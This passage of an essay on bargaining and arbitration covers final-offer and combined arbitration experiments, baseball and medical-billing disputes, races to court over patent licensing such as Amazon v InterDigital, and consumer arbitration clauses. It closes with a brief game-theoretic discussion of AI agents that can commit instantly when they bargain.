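The result also depends on what the arbitrator does. Rabow (1985), in *Response to "Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration"*, argued that the procedure is very effective under a different model of the arbitrator, and that arbitrators may be able to make it work by the way they conduct it. An account of practice in New Jersey from the National Academy of Arbitrators (1990) fits this view. Arbitrators there also mediated during the hearing, helping the parties talk and telling them when a position was unreasonable. A party that heard this almost always changed its position before the hearing closed, for fear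 of losing. In terms of the formula, the arbitrator's hints reduced the uncertainty and therefore the gap.

### What a head start is worth

Final-offer arbitration may not bring the offers together, but it protects well against a race to commit. Suppose the union publicly binds itself to demand 130 before the employer chooses an offer. In Schelling's house sale, a seller facing such a commitment had to accept the buyer's price or lose the sale. This employer can offer 87.5 and let the arbitrator choose. The union then wins only 19 per cent of the time, and the average award falls to about 95.6.

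A more modest commitment doesn't help the union either. If it announces that it will ask for 112.5, the employer's best reply is still 87.5, and the average award is still 100. Brams and Merrill treated final-offer arbitration as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. When such a game has a stable pair of offers, neither side can raise its average result by fixing its offer first.

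Commitments can still matter in the talks before arbitration. If a hearing costs each side 3, the union prefers any settlement above 97 to a hearing, and the employer prefers any settlement below 103. A union that has bound itself to refuse anything under 102 may get 102. But the two sides are competing only over a range of 6, the combined cost of the hearing, rather than over everything they have to divide. This limit holds only as long as neither side can escape arbitration and the arbitrator ignores the parties' commitments.

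### What happened in the laboratory

If both sides know the same facts and a hearing costs them something, simple theory predicts that they will always settle, but in experiments people often don't.

Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1992), in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, replaced the arbitrator with random draws from a fixed set of possible awards, so they could change the rule while keeping the arbitrator's opinions the same. Disputes were at least as frequent under final-offer arbitration as under comparable conventional arbitration, contrary to what Stevens had hoped. Bargainers under conventional arbitration did settle more often when the award was harder to predict, which fits his idea about risk. Disputes were far less frequent when there was no arbitrator and a pair that failed to agree lost everything, because people take less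 care to avoid failure when an arbitrator makes it less painful.

*Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration* (Brams and Merrill, 1986) tries to improve the final-offer rule with a mixture of the two methods, called combined arbitration. If the arbitrator's preferred figure lies between the two offers, she must choose the closer offer. If it lies outside them, she imposes her own figure. Suppose a union asks for 105 and the arbitrator prefers 120. The union gets 105 under the final-offer rule but 120 under the combined rule, so it loses nothing by asking for less. In theory, if the arbitrator's likely figures follow a symmetrical bell curve, both sides will offer the median and so agree without a ruling.

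*A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution* (Dickinson, 2004) tested this with 48 pairs of students. Each pair bargained for 20 two-minute rounds, with $2 at stake in each. They played five rounds under each of the three kinds of arbitration and five with no arbitrator. Without an arbitrator, a pair that failed to agree got nothing. Disputes were most common under combined arbitration, which was supposed to eliminate them, though the difference from final-offer arbitration was small enough to be chance. Disputes were less common under conventional arbitration and least common with no arbitrator.

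Dickinson's explanation is optimism. Suppose the union expects an average award of 105, the employer expects 95, and a hearing costs each side 3. The union won't accept less than 102 and the employer won't pay more than 98, so they can't settle even though both want to avoid the hearing. Stevens wanted the risk to frighten both sides into settling, but a less predictable procedure also leaves more room for each side to be too optimistic about winning.

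In *Alternative dispute resolution*, a review of the research, Dickinson (2014) concluded that optimism hinders settlement more than attitudes to risk do. In the experiments he reviewed, disputes became less frequent when a neutral person first recommended a non-binding settlement, even if the arbitrator later ignored it. Dickinson thought the recommendation gave overconfident bargainers a better idea of what an arbitrator would consider fair. He also warned that repeated use of arbitration may make people dependent on it.

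### Making the loser's offer set the award

Another new rule, amended final-offer arbitration, penalises the losing side in proportion to its own exaggeration. The side whose offer is closer to the arbitrator's figure still wins, but the award is the arbitrator's figure moved in the winner's favour by the distance between that figure and the loser's offer.

Suppose A and B are dividing $100, and the arbitrator thinks A should get $55. A asks for $60, and B offers A $30. A is closer and wins. B's offer was $25 away from the arbitrator's figure, so A gets $55 plus $25, or $80. If B had offered $45, A would still have won, but only $65. A's own demand affects whether it wins but not how much it wins, so A loses nothing by being reasonable. In theory, both sides propose the award they expect from the arbitrator on average.

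In *Amended Final Offer Arbitration is Promising*, Deck, Farmer and Zeng (2004) compared this rule with ordinary final-offer arbitration. Students first learned how the rule worked by submitting offers directly to a computerised arbitrator for 15 rounds. In each of the next ten rounds, they had a minute to agree on how to divide 100 experimental dollars, and each lost 15 if they failed. They settled 93 per cent of the time under the amended rule and 75 per cent under the ordinary one. Their offers also converged under the amended rule, as the theory predicts.

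The result is encouraging, but the experiment didn't include conventional arbitration, which had produced fewer disputes than the final-offer rule in earlier tests. The amended rule can also award more than the total being divided. If the parties are dividing $100, the arbitrator thinks A should get $75, and B has offered nothing, A is awarded $150 and B has to pay the extra $50. Real parties may not agree to such a rule. Dickinson warned more generally in a review that the new procedures are complicated and that none had clearly produced more settlements than conventional arbitration.

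### Talking before or after the offers

A change in timing may be easier to adopt. Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening (2024) pointed out in *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* that in most earlier experiments, people negotiated first and submitted final offers only if the talks failed. Under the American Arbitration Association's default rules, the parties instead exchange offers two weeks before the hearing, which leaves them time to negotiate knowing both offers.

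Dorobiala and colleagues tested both versions on 204 University of Alabama students in 1,530 negotiations. The claimant knew whether her case was strong or weak, while the defendant knew only that one case in three was strong. The arbitrator was equally likely to favour any award from $0.50 to $3.00 in a weak case, or from $2.50 to $5.00 in a strong one. The defendant made a single settlement offer, and if the claimant refused it, each paid 75 cents for the hearing.

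| Rule | Disputes that theory predicts | Disputes that occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional arbitration | 33% | 41% |
| Final-offer arbitration, talks before offers | 33% | 56% |
| Final-offer arbitration, talks after offers | 25% | 37% |

The difference between 41 and 37 per cent could easily be chance, but the version with talks first did clearly worse than the other two, probably because it makes a weak case unexpectedly valuable. If the claimant refuses a settlement, the defendant infers that her case is strong and submits a cautious final offer of $2.50. A claimant with a weak case who refuses can therefore expect $2.55 on average, or $1.80 after paying for the hearing. Under conventional arbitration she could expect only $1.00. Many defendants overlooked this. With talks first, 35 per cent of their settlement offers were too low for even a weak claimant to accept, compared with 5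 per cent under conventional arbitration.

When the offers come first, the claimant has to name a figure before the talks. If she asks for $3.00, she reveals that her case is weak. She can bluff by asking for $5.00, but if her case is weak, the arbitrator will then probably choose the defendant's figure. As with other sealed offers, neither side has to name its figure first. Unlike a settlement escrow, this procedure reveals offers that don't match, but only after both sides have had to make serious ones.

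### Police pay in New Jersey

The laboratory results concern how often people settle, so a change in New Jersey law gives better evidence on whether final-offer arbitration makes offers more moderate. Until 1996, when police and fire unions and their employers couldn't agree on pay, they went to final-offer arbitration unless both sides preferred conventional arbitration. That year, the state made conventional arbitration the default, partly because people thought the old rule favoured the unions.

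Kong and colleagues studied 586 final-offer cases from 1978 to 1995, in which the union's offer exceeded the employer's by an average of 1.7 percentage points of pay. They used these cases to estimate how each side chose its offers, then simulated what the parties in later disputes, which went to conventional arbitration, would have offered under final-offer arbitration. The parties' actual offers were more than twice as far apart as the simulated ones. This is the best support for Stevens's argument, though it depends on the simulation being right.

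Kong and colleagues estimated that final offers also gave the arbitrator information more than twice as precise as the positions parties took under conventional arbitration. But an arbitrator who must choose between two figures can't make full use of that information. On balance, conventional awards came closer to the ideal pay rise, the one that best served the public interest as New Jersey law defines it. Nobody can observe that ideal, so this finding relies more heavily on the model than the finding about the gap between offers does.

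*Models of Arbitrator Behavior* (Ashenfelter and Bloom, 1983) found that the arbitrators were impartial even though the unions won most of the final-offer cases. The unions had more to fear from losing, so they made more cautious offers, as Farber's analysis would predict, and those offers were more likely to win. A one-sided record of wins therefore doesn't prove that an arbitrator is biased.

### Baseball salaries

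Major League Baseball has used final-offer arbitration since 1974 for players who have a few years' experience but aren't yet free to join another club. If a player and club haven't agreed on a salary by a January deadline, they exchange figures. If they still don't agree, a panel hears the case and chooses one of the two figures.

The deadline produces a rush of agreements. On the morning of the 2024 deadline, about 100 players still had no agreement, but only 23 had to exchange figures, according to Major League Baseball's *Arb deadline recap* (2024). That number was down from a record 33 the year before. Hall (2026) reports in *18 arbitration-eligible players fail to reach settlements ahead of 2026 deadline* that it was 17 in 2025 and 18 in 2026.

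Twelve of the 18 cases went to a hearing in 2026, and the players won eight. Since the system began, clubs have won 362 hearings and players 278, according to AP's *Marlins win arbitration hearing vs. pitcher Calvin Faucher*. Hearings have averaged about 12 a year, and neither side can be sure of winning one.

In theScore's *2026 Major League Baseball Salary Arbitration Winners and Losers*, the player's and club's figures typically differ by about 19 per cent of their midpoint. One of the narrowest gaps was for the catcher Tyler Stephenson, who asked for $6.8 million and was offered $6.55 million. The widest was for the pitcher Tarik Skubal, who asked for $32 million and was offered $19 million by the Detroit Tigers. CBS Sports reports that this gap was the largest in the system's history and that Skubal won. He had just been named his league's best pitcher for the second year running, so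 arbitrators had few similar players to compare him with. The formula predicts wide gaps in such cases. If both sides care only about the average result, a $13 million gap corresponds to a standard deviation of about $5 million in the salary arbitrators might think fair.

Even in a hearing over Stephenson's $250,000, a club may have more at stake than one player's pay, because each salary becomes a comparison for later players. Many clubs also refuse to negotiate one-year salaries once the two sides have exchanged figures. This policy is a commitment that pressures players to settle before the deadline. But it also prevents the two sides from discussing those salaries after seeing both figures, and such talks reduced disputes in Dorobiala and colleagues' experiment.

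### Medical bills

The No Surprises Act, which took effect in the United States in 2022, protects patients from large unexpected bills from doctors and hospitals outside their insurer's network. The insurer and the provider must settle the price between themselves, and if they can't agree, either may start final-offer arbitration.

CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare and helps run the arbitration system, reports in *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files* that parties started about 2.56 million disputes in 2025. MoneyGeek's *Federal Surprise-Billing Arbitration Drew 2.6 Million Disputes in 2025, Far Above Projections* puts disputes from doctors and hospitals, excluding air ambulances, at 145 times the projected rate. Arbitrators decided about 2.23 million cases that year, and providers won about 86 per cent of them.

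Some of these were wins by default, because an arbitrator must rule against a party that fails to submit an offer or pay its fees. But in the second half of 2025 providers also won 84 per cent of the cases in which both sides took part.

Awards are far above the law's benchmark, the qualifying payment amount, which is roughly the insurer's median in-network price for the service. Levin-Scherz (2026) reports in *No Surprises Act Arbitration May Narrow Networks and Raise ACA Marketplace Premiums* that providers receive more than four times the benchmark on average. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, reports that awards in neurology and surgery are typically 15 to 25 times the benchmark. Providers reply that insurers keep the benchmark too low by including prices agreed with doctors who would never perform the service.

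Atta (2026) reports in *No Surprises Act Arbitration Added $8.39B in 2025 Plan Obligations* that arbitration added an estimated $8.39 billion to what employers' health plans owed for 2025, though the effect on premiums is unclear. Levin-Scherz describes a study of health plans that individuals buy on public marketplaces, which found that radiologists, anaesthetists and emergency doctors left these plans' networks more often once arbitration became available. A fallback that pays one side very well gives that side less reason to sign a contract.

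### Why the same rule works so differently

Part of the contrast comes from the size of the two fields. At most a few hundred ballplayers are eligible for arbitration each year, while American doctors send out enormous numbers of bills. The fields differ more in how many disputes enter the system than in what happens to them afterwards. Two thirds of the baseball players who exchanged figures in 2026 went to a hearing, and about 79 per cent of the medical disputes that closed in the second half of 2025 ended with an arbitrator's decision.

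A baseball player and his club can both look up his statistics and what similar players earn, so both can make a fair guess at what a panel will think. In medical disputes, insurers often base their offers on the qualifying payment amount, while providers often base theirs on what insurers have paid in the past. Each side can believe its own standard is right. The Niskanen Center argues that the system fails to tie awards to any reasonable benchmark.

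Stevens's idea also requires both sides to fear the hearing. Clubs and players each lose often enough to worry, and they have to work together the following season. A medical provider has much less to fear. Suppose an insurer has paid $200, the provider asks for $800, and arbitration costs the provider $100 whether it wins or loses. With an 85 per cent chance of winning, the provider gains $410 on average by going to arbitration, and it would still gain on average with any chance above one in six. Large companies can file thousands of these disputes with much the same paperwork. Three organisations started about 38 per cent of all disputes in the second half of 2025, according to CMS. Georgetown CHIR's *The No Surprises Act IDR Process* reports that insurers have begun to sue some of the biggest filers.

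Insurers might lose less often if they offered more. If the insurer offers the benchmark price of $100 and the provider asks for $400, the halfway point is $250, so an arbitrator who thinks $260 is fair must award $400. If the insurer had offered $200, the halfway point would have been $300, and the insurer would have won. Canada made a similar mistake in tax disputes with the United States. It lost all three final-offer cases between 2010 and 2012, and tax experts from both countries said it had asked for too much, according to Trainor.

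Insurers may have a reason to keep their offers low anyway. Providers often cite what an insurer paid in the past, so a generous offer today can become evidence against the insurer in thousands of later cases. Each insurer may then prefer losing most of its hearings to conceding a higher price in all of them. This effect, which the formula for a single dispute leaves out, brings back the old fear of conceding, because a concession harms the insurer in the next dispute even if it helps in this one.

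In May 2026, federal regulators completed a rule that cuts the fees for an arbitration dispute by more than 85 per cent, according to BHM's *CMS Final Rule Reshapes Federal IDR Process Under No Surprises Act*. Lower fees help small practices pursue good claims that were not worth the expense before. They also weaken one of the few reasons for a provider to settle when it expects to win.

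## What does agreeing to arbitrate in advance prevent?

The No Surprises Act sends American insurers and doctors to a single procedure. Usually no such law covers disputes between companies from different countries, and several courts may be able to hear the case. Each company prefers some courts to others, perhaps because one is close to home, works faster or is more likely to ban a rival's products. The first to sue often gets the court it wants, so both have a reason to sue early, even while they are still trying to settle. Companies can remove that reason by putting an arbitration clause in their contract before a dispute arises.

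### The race to court

If two parties bring the same dispute in different US federal courts, judges generally favour the case filed first. Anyone who wants an exception has to justify it, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware has noted. Either side can file first. For example, a company that expects a patent owner to sue can ask a court to declare that it hasn't infringed the patent.

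Filing a day earlier can decide which court hears a dispute. After the patent owner SmartPhone sued Huawei Device in Texas, Huawei sued SmartPhone in California the next day. The case stayed in Texas, even though Huawei claimed rights under a licence that named a different court for disputes, according to Kacedon, Paul and Stroud's *Case Stays in Court Where It Was First Filed* (2014). In *Sportradar US LLC v. Sportscastr, Inc* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware called the case a "race-to-the-courthouse patent dispute" and transferred it to Texas, where a similar case had begun earlier.

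Judges can make an exception to the first-to-file rule for an anticipatory suit, which a party files because it knows the other side is about to sue. Communications Test Design (CTDI) sued Contec in Pennsylvania while the two companies were negotiating over patents. Contec sued in New York six days later. The Pennsylvania judge declined to hear CTDI's case, and an appeals court upheld that decision, partly because the first suit had disrupted the negotiations (IPWatchdog's *Equitable Considerations Warranted Departure from First-To-File Rule* (2020)). The judge wrote that CTDI could not "string Contec along just long enough to get the judicial drop" (IP Update's *Nefarious Motives Could Mean No Declaratory Judgment for You*).

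The exception makes it only slightly safer to negotiate before suing. Whether a suit counts as anticipatory depends heavily on the facts, according to CCB Journal, so a company that negotiates first can't be sure a judge will apply the exception.

In Europe, a company that expected a lawsuit could once stall it by filing first in a slow court, often an Italian one, and asking for a declaration that it had done nothing wrong. Other EU courts then had to wait until the slow court decided whether it could hear the case, which might take years. Lawyers called this tactic the Italian torpedo. In 2003 the European Court of Justice held that the other courts had to wait even if the parties' contract named one of them as the only court for disputes.

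The EU changed this with Article 31(2) of the recast Brussels I Regulation, which was adopted in 2012 and has applied since January 2015. Once a party files in the court named in the contract, other EU courts must pause the case until that court has decided whether it has jurisdiction. Suing first in a slow court now gains little, as long as the other side files promptly in the named court. The regulation doesn't cover arbitration, which depends on an older and much wider treaty.

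### How an arbitration clause holds

Suppose a German manufacturer buys parts from a Brazilian supplier, and they agree in their contract that three arbitrators in Singapore will decide any dispute. The parts arrive late. The supplier expects a claim, so it sues first, in Brazil.

The manufacturer shows the Brazilian court the arbitration clause. Brazil is one of more than 170 states that have joined the 1958 New York Convention, so its courts must refer the parties to arbitration if either asks. The courts can refuse only if the clause is void, no longer in force or impossible to carry out, for instance because it names an institution that never existed.

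The supplier might then argue that the manufacturer obtained the whole contract by fraud, so the arbitration clause is worthless too. Most countries' laws reject this argument by treating the clause as a separate agreement. The arbitrators can decide whether the contract is valid, and they keep that power even if they find that it isn't. To escape arbitration, the supplier has to challenge the clause itself, for example by showing that it never agreed to anything.

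Arbitrators may also rule on their own jurisdiction, so the supplier can't stop the case just by disputing their authority, though it can ask a court in Singapore to review their ruling. If the supplier refuses to choose an arbitrator, the institution that runs the procedure can choose one for it. The hearing can also go ahead without the supplier if it doesn't attend.

If the manufacturer wins, it can take the award to any state in the convention where the supplier has assets, and the courts there must normally enforce it. They may refuse if the clause was invalid, if the losing side had no proper chance to present its case, if the arbitrators decided something outside the clause, or if the parties had agreed on a different procedure or panel. They may also refuse if the award isn't yet binding, if a court where the arbitration took place has set it aside, if their own law doesn't allow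 arbitration of the subject, or if enforcement would violate public policy. They may not refuse merely because the arbitrators got the facts or the law wrong.

The supplier has therefore gained almost nothing by suing first. Both sides still have some reason to rush, because either may ask a court for an urgent order, such as one that freezes a bank account. The clause also settles only who will decide, not the rule the arbitrators will use to choose an award.

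### Signing before anyone knows who will be faster

The economist Steven Shavell distinguished agreements to arbitrate made before a dispute from those made afterwards. Before a dispute, both parties may gain from agreeing to a cheaper or more accurate procedure, and the agreement can also improve their behaviour. A parts supplier who knows that engineers will judge its work has more reason to do it well. Once the parts have arrived, an agreement can no longer improve that work, and the parties will agree only if both prefer arbitration to the lawsuit they now face.

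Agreeing to arbitrate after a dispute has begun is harder if one side has a head start in filing a lawsuit. Suppose firms A and B may one day disagree over $1 million. Each expects to get 60 per cent of the money in its own home court and 40 per cent in the other's. The case goes to the home court of whichever firm files first, and a lawsuit costs each firm $100,000. Arbitration would cost each firm $50,000 and, on average, split the money evenly. The table shows what each firm keeps on average, in thousands of dollars.

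| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit, A files first | 500 | 300 |
| Lawsuit, B files first | 300 | 500 |
| Lawsuit, each equally likely to file first | 400 | 400 |
| Arbitration | 450 | 450 |

Before the dispute, if neither firm knows who will file first, both prefer arbitration. Once A has filed, it expects 500 from the lawsuit and won't accept 450 from arbitration. B could still persuade A to arbitrate by paying it between 50 and 150, since arbitration would save the firms 100 in total. But they would have to bargain over that payment, and A would keep the value of having filed first.

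Even before a dispute arises, a firm may have no reason to sign. If A has faster lawyers and expects to file first more than three times in four, it does better on average without the clause. For both firms to want to sign, they need to be uncertain about who will have the advantage, as well as have no current dispute.

### When there was no clause

Disputes over patents in technical standards don't meet that condition. A video service has to use the same compression methods as everyone else's devices, and other companies may own patents on those methods. Owners usually promise the standards body that they will license such patents to anyone on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, but the promise doesn't fix a price. The version that owners give the International Telecommunication Union, which sets video standards, doesn't provide for arbitration either, according to the UK Court of Appeal's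 *Acer Incorporated & Anor v Nokia Technologies Oy* (2026).

Both sides know their roles from the start. The owner wants courts that will quickly ban the user's products, because a company facing a ban will pay more. The user wants a court that will set a worldwide price and keep its products on sale in the meantime. Some licences have arbitrators set the renewal price, but this is not settled practice in the industry.

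Courts have also competed for jurisdiction by issuing anti-suit injunctions, which order a litigant not to pursue a case in another country. In August 2020 China's Supreme People's Court held that Chinese courts could issue such orders against patent owners and fine them 1 million yuan for each day they disobeyed (China IP Law Update's *WTO Reverses on Appeal EU’s Loss Regarding China’s Anti-Suit Injunctions* (2025)). The EU challenged the policy at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and in July 2025 WTO arbitrators found that it broke the treaty on intellectual property. They reasoned that members must not frustrate one another's systems for protecting patents (IPPT's *WTO Arbitration* (2026)). A second case, over Chinese courts setting worldwide licence terms, was still pending in October 2026 (Comparative Patent Remedies' *Hernández on Judicial Extraterritoriality* (2026)).

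The ruling hasn't stopped such orders. Comparative Patent Remedies' *Antisuit Injunctions Have Not Gone Away* (2026) describes a trademark dispute between the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia and its Chinese subsidiary, which appears to operate independently. A court in Jiangsu barred the Dutch company from suing the subsidiary for infringement anywhere in the world. In early November 2026 a Dutch court ordered the subsidiary not to enforce that ban in the EU. In June a Texas judge had ordered Chinese companies to stop pursuing a case in Guangdong that depended on an American patent for garden hoses. The law professor Hannah Buxbaum objected that the judge should at least have considered letting both cases continue. If the Chinese court had finished first, an American court could still have refused to recognise its judgment.

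### Amazon and InterDigital

The longest exchange of orders began with a new kind of declaration by the Court of Appeal in London. Comparative Patent Remedies (2025) recounts that, in a 2024 case between Panasonic and Xiaomi, the court declared that a willing patent owner would grant a temporary licence while the court worked out the final price. Courts that issue bans saw these declarations as interference, because a user with such a licence no longer has to fear a ban elsewhere.

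In August 2025 Amazon asked the High Court in London to set licence terms for InterDigital's video patents, with a temporary licence in the meantime. On 30 September the Mannheim division of the Unified Patent Court, which hears patent cases for many EU countries, ordered Amazon to stop seeking the temporary licence, without first hearing Amazon's side. A Munich court issued a similar order.

The English judge, Richard Meade, describes what happened next in his UK High Court judgment, *Amazon.Com, Inc & Ors v Interdigital VC Holdings, Inc & Ors* (2026). On 20 October he ordered InterDigital not to obstruct the rest of the English case. In December the Mannheim judges ruled that their own order also covered part of what remained of that case, and that Amazon might already have broken it. InterDigital, which had asked for the Mannheim order, told Meade that it disagreed with their ruling.

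By February 2026 the companies had almost agreed to withdraw all their orders against each other. The Mannheim judges wouldn't accept a truce that let Amazon keep its claim for damages if InterDigital refused a licence on the terms set in London. On 27 February they found Amazon in breach and required it, under threat of fines in the tens of millions of euros, to declare in both courts that it would limit its claim. The Mannheim order also restricted attempts to fight it from abroad, so Amazon couldn't even comment on Meade's idea of narrowing it.

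Meade gave way on 5 March, writing that "one or other court has to make the decision to take no further action". It was the seventh hearing he had spent wholly or largely on the competing orders. He thought the Mannheim court had treated Amazon unfairly, but its judges were also trying to protect their own proceedings. Osborne Clarke's *InterDigital v Amazon (UPC_CFI_936/2025)* notes that they had barred Amazon from using injunctions or similar measures to stop InterDigital enforcing its patents before them. As with Schelling's crossing letters, each court had bound someone to a position the other couldn't accept, and neither had a rule for what to do next.

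The companies then agreed to arbitrate, and the last party signed on 31 May, nine months after Amazon had gone to court, according to ip fray's *InterDigital-Amazon binding arbitration agreement was reached shortly after UPC CoA hearing* (2026). But when InterDigital announced the deal in June, Amazon replied that the two sides were still negotiating and had signed nothing (ip fray's *Amazon contradicts InterDigital’s announcement on dispute resolution* (2026)). TMTPost's *亚马逊与InterDigital的诉讼因视频专利授权协议暂停审理* dates an arbitration agreement to 6 July. On 15 July InterDigital withdrew its Mannheim application with Amazon's consent, so the UPC Court of Appeal's *Order of the Court of Appeal of the Unified Patent Court* (2026) closed the case without deciding whether the original order had been lawful.

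The timing fits Shavell's distinction. In May both sides lost confidence in the courts they had chosen. An English ruling in another case had weakened Amazon's position, and ip fray reports that the appeal judges in Luxembourg seemed inclined to read InterDigital's Mannheim order narrowly. Each side had less to lose by arbitrating because it now expected less advantage from its chosen court.

Other companies stopped litigating infringement sooner. Huawei and TP-Link agreed to let the English court set their licence terms, as did Nokia with Warner Bros and Paramount. In both disputes the patent owner withdrew its infringement claims, according to *Amazon and InterDigital will settle their FRAND dispute through arbitration* (Klos, 2026). Arbitrators can also set licence terms. In 2025 a panel set the price of Samsung's eight-year licence from InterDigital at $1.05 billion after a ten-day hearing,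 according to InterDigital's lawyers at Alston & Bird (2025).

### Consent under pressure

The English ruling that weakened Amazon's position came in a dispute between Nokia and the computer makers Acer and Asus. Nokia had sued them in Germany, the United States, Brazil and India, and in the Unified Patent Court. It offered them an immediate licence at a price that arbitrators would later adjust. Each side would choose one arbitrator, and no arbitrator could come from either side's home country. Acer and Asus wanted the English court to set the price instead, and argued that nobody can be made to arbitrate without consenting.

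On 12 May 2026 the UK Court of Appeal agreed that arbitration needs consent but ruled for Nokia. It said Acer and Asus were free to refuse the offer to arbitrate, but terms set by a neutral panel would be reasonable, so companies that refused them couldn't ask an English court to declare other terms. Acer and Asus accepted that arbitration has a practical advantage here. One panel can set worldwide terms and courts in many countries will enforce its award, whereas a national court's orders usually apply only in its own country.

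The ruling may prevent some future races, but it leaves much of the choice to the patent owner. Nokia had accepted the English court in its dispute with Warner Bros and Paramount while insisting on arbitration with Acer and Asus. The judges were troubled by the inconsistency but allowed it. They did not decide whether a user could rely on its own arbitration offer if the patent owner refused.

Acer and Asus had expert lawyers and knew what they were refusing. Most people who accept an arbitration clause do so when they open a bank account or start a job, and the bank or employer wrote the clause. The argument for advance agreement is much weaker in these cases. A bank knows it will face thousands of similar complaints, while a customer may never have one. Unless both sides understand the clause, signing it is poor evidence that both expect to gain.

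In a 2015 study of such clauses, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that fewer than 7 per cent of the surveyed credit card customers who had one realised that they couldn't sue in court. Among cases from 2010 and 2011 with a known decision, arbitrators gave consumers some relief on 32 of 158 claims and gave companies relief on 227 of 244. These figures don't prove bias, because many of the companies' claims were for unpaid debts and some consumers never took part in the arbitration.

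In the markets the study covered, consumers brought only about 25 arbitrations a year for claims of $1,000 or less. Few people will arbitrate alone over a $30 fee, and arbitration clauses usually forbid them to join a class action, in which one lawsuit covers many customers. A clause can therefore prevent small claims altogether.

Alexander Colvin studied 1,213 arbitration awards in employment cases brought under procedures that employers had written. Employees won 21 per cent of the time, less often than employees win at trial. They did worse still when the arbitrator had already handled a case for the same employer. The comparison with trials is imperfect, because judges throw out many weak lawsuits before trial, and arbitration may be the only affordable route for a worker with a small claim. But employees' worse results with repeat arbitrators are a reason to doubt that a panel is neutral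 when only one side expects to use it again.

Companies can also drop an arbitration clause when it stops working in their favour. Amazon removed the clause from its customer terms in 2021, after lawyers filed about 75,000 separate demands, each of which could cost the company fees. In 2022 the US Congress let people who allege sexual harassment or assault go to court despite an earlier clause, so they can choose once they know what the dispute is about.

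### Does a safety net stop people learning to settle?

Even with a fair clause, bargainers who can rely on an arbitrator may stop working to reach a settlement themselves. Critics have long warned of this and call it the narcotic effect. Bolton and Katok (1998), in *Reinterpreting Arbitration’s Narcotic Effect*, tested for it with students at Penn State University. Earlier researchers had assumed that without arbitration, the chance of a dispute stays the same from one negotiation to the next. Bolton and Katok suspected that bargainers get better at settling with practice, and asked whether arbitration slows that improvement.

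In each of 12 rounds, the same two players divided 100 chips worth 24 cents each. Both proposed a division at the same time. If the proposals didn't match, each player saw the other's and chose whether to accept it or insist on their own. If both insisted, there was a dispute, and without an arbitrator both got nothing. In the main version with an arbitrator, both got the same award, which averaged 45 chips and never exceeded 50, so an even split was at least as good for both. Four further versions did not introduce an arbitrator until the seventh round.

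| Version | Average awards, in chips | Disputes in rounds 1–6 | Disputes in rounds 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arbitrator | None | 18.0% | 6.7% |
| Arbitrator throughout | 45 and 45 | 36.7% | 22.0% |
| Arbitrator from round 7 | 45 and 45 | 20.4% | 39.5% |
| Arbitrator from round 7, lower awards | 40 and 40 | 11.7% | 22.2% |
| Arbitrator from round 7, no chips lost | 50 and 50 | 12.8% | 43.6% |
| Arbitrator from round 7, one side favoured | 65 and 35 | 14.1% | 67.3% |

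Pairs that had an arbitrator throughout had more disputes from the start, but their disputes still fell by 40 per cent between the first half and the second, compared with 63 per cent for pairs without one. Pairs learned almost entirely from past disputes. Each one narrowed the gap between the two sides' offers by about 9 chips without an arbitrator, but by only about 2 with one. Bolton and Katok found slower learning with an arbitrator in every version except the one with the biased arbitrator, where the effect was unclear.

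Pairs who had bargained alone for six rounds had about as many disputes once an arbitrator was introduced as pairs who had one from the beginning, so their earlier practice didn't carry over. A company that has always settled with its suppliers may therefore settle less often after adding an arbitration clause to its contracts.

Arbitration can reduce waste even if it makes disputes more common. In the main version, the pair lost an average of 10 chips in a dispute with an arbitrator and all 100 in a dispute without one. Disputes in the later rounds therefore wasted about 2 chips per round with an arbitrator and nearly 7 without. Arbitration would have wasted more chips only if disputes had become less than a tenth as common without it as with it. Arbitration could do more harm than good between partners who deal with each other for many years, or where the award is much worse than what the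 parties could have arranged themselves, as in a complicated wage agreement whose details the arbitrator doesn't know.

Making arbitration more expensive reduced disputes. The dispute rate in the later rounds was 39.5 per cent when the average award was 45 chips and 22.2 per cent when it was 40. But each dispute cost the pair about 20 chips at the lower award, rather than 10, so the average loss was about 4 chips per round in both cases.

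## What changes when the bargainers can commit instantly?

An arbitrator can help only if a dispute lasts long enough to reach one. Amazon and InterDigital fought for months before they arranged to arbitrate, and even when CTDI and Contec raced each other to court, they filed their lawsuits six days apart. AI agents that can bind themselves in software could both lock in incompatible demands within a fraction of a second, before anyone else knows they disagree. No human can step in that quickly, so the agents need a rule for handling incompatible demands before they meet.

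Software may also remove much of the doubt about whether a commitment will hold. A union leader's commitment may fail if supporters calm down, but a program that nobody can alter will follow its instructions. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, this greater certainty makes clashes more common. If both sides try to commit and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.99, they clash 98 per cent of the time. Against a rival who is sure to try, a side then gains only about half a per cent of the pie by trying too, so it would give way if committing had even a small cost. But committing in software may cost almost nothing, and an agent often won't know what its rival is about to do.

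An AI agent's bare promise offers no such certainty. The title of *Empty Commitments* (2026) refers to promises an agent cannot keep, for instance because it won't run again after handing control back to its user.

### Before the bargaining starts

Much of the contest between such agents may happen before they bargain. Anthony DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) divides the contest into two phases. In the bargaining phase, two agents called Alice and Bob tell each other what they demand and what they will do if they can't agree. They divide whatever is at stake if their demands are compatible. If they lock in incompatible demands, each does what it said it would do, which may be to walk away or fight.

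Each agent bargains by a procedure it chose earlier, which DiGiovanni calls a program. Alice's program might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in, and otherwise insist on at least half. So an agent that can commit instantly doesn't have to choose between a rigid demand and surrender.

In the earlier phase, each agent decides which commitments to make and when, and how much to learn about the other's commitments first. It can also think longer or develop better ways to bind itself. An agent might first commit to a general principle, such as treating both sides alike, and choose its exact program after more thought. The phase ends when each agent knows which program the other has committed to.

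An agent may also choose not to learn what the other has committed to. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program that she can't yet commit to. Bob could use the delay to commit to a high demand, but this helps him only if Alice learns of it and gives way. She can therefore block news of Bob's commitments until she has made her own. Schelling's house buyer gained nothing from a bet that the seller couldn't see, and Alice uses the same fact to protect herself. The danger is that Bob may do the same, in which case both commit without knowing what the other has done.

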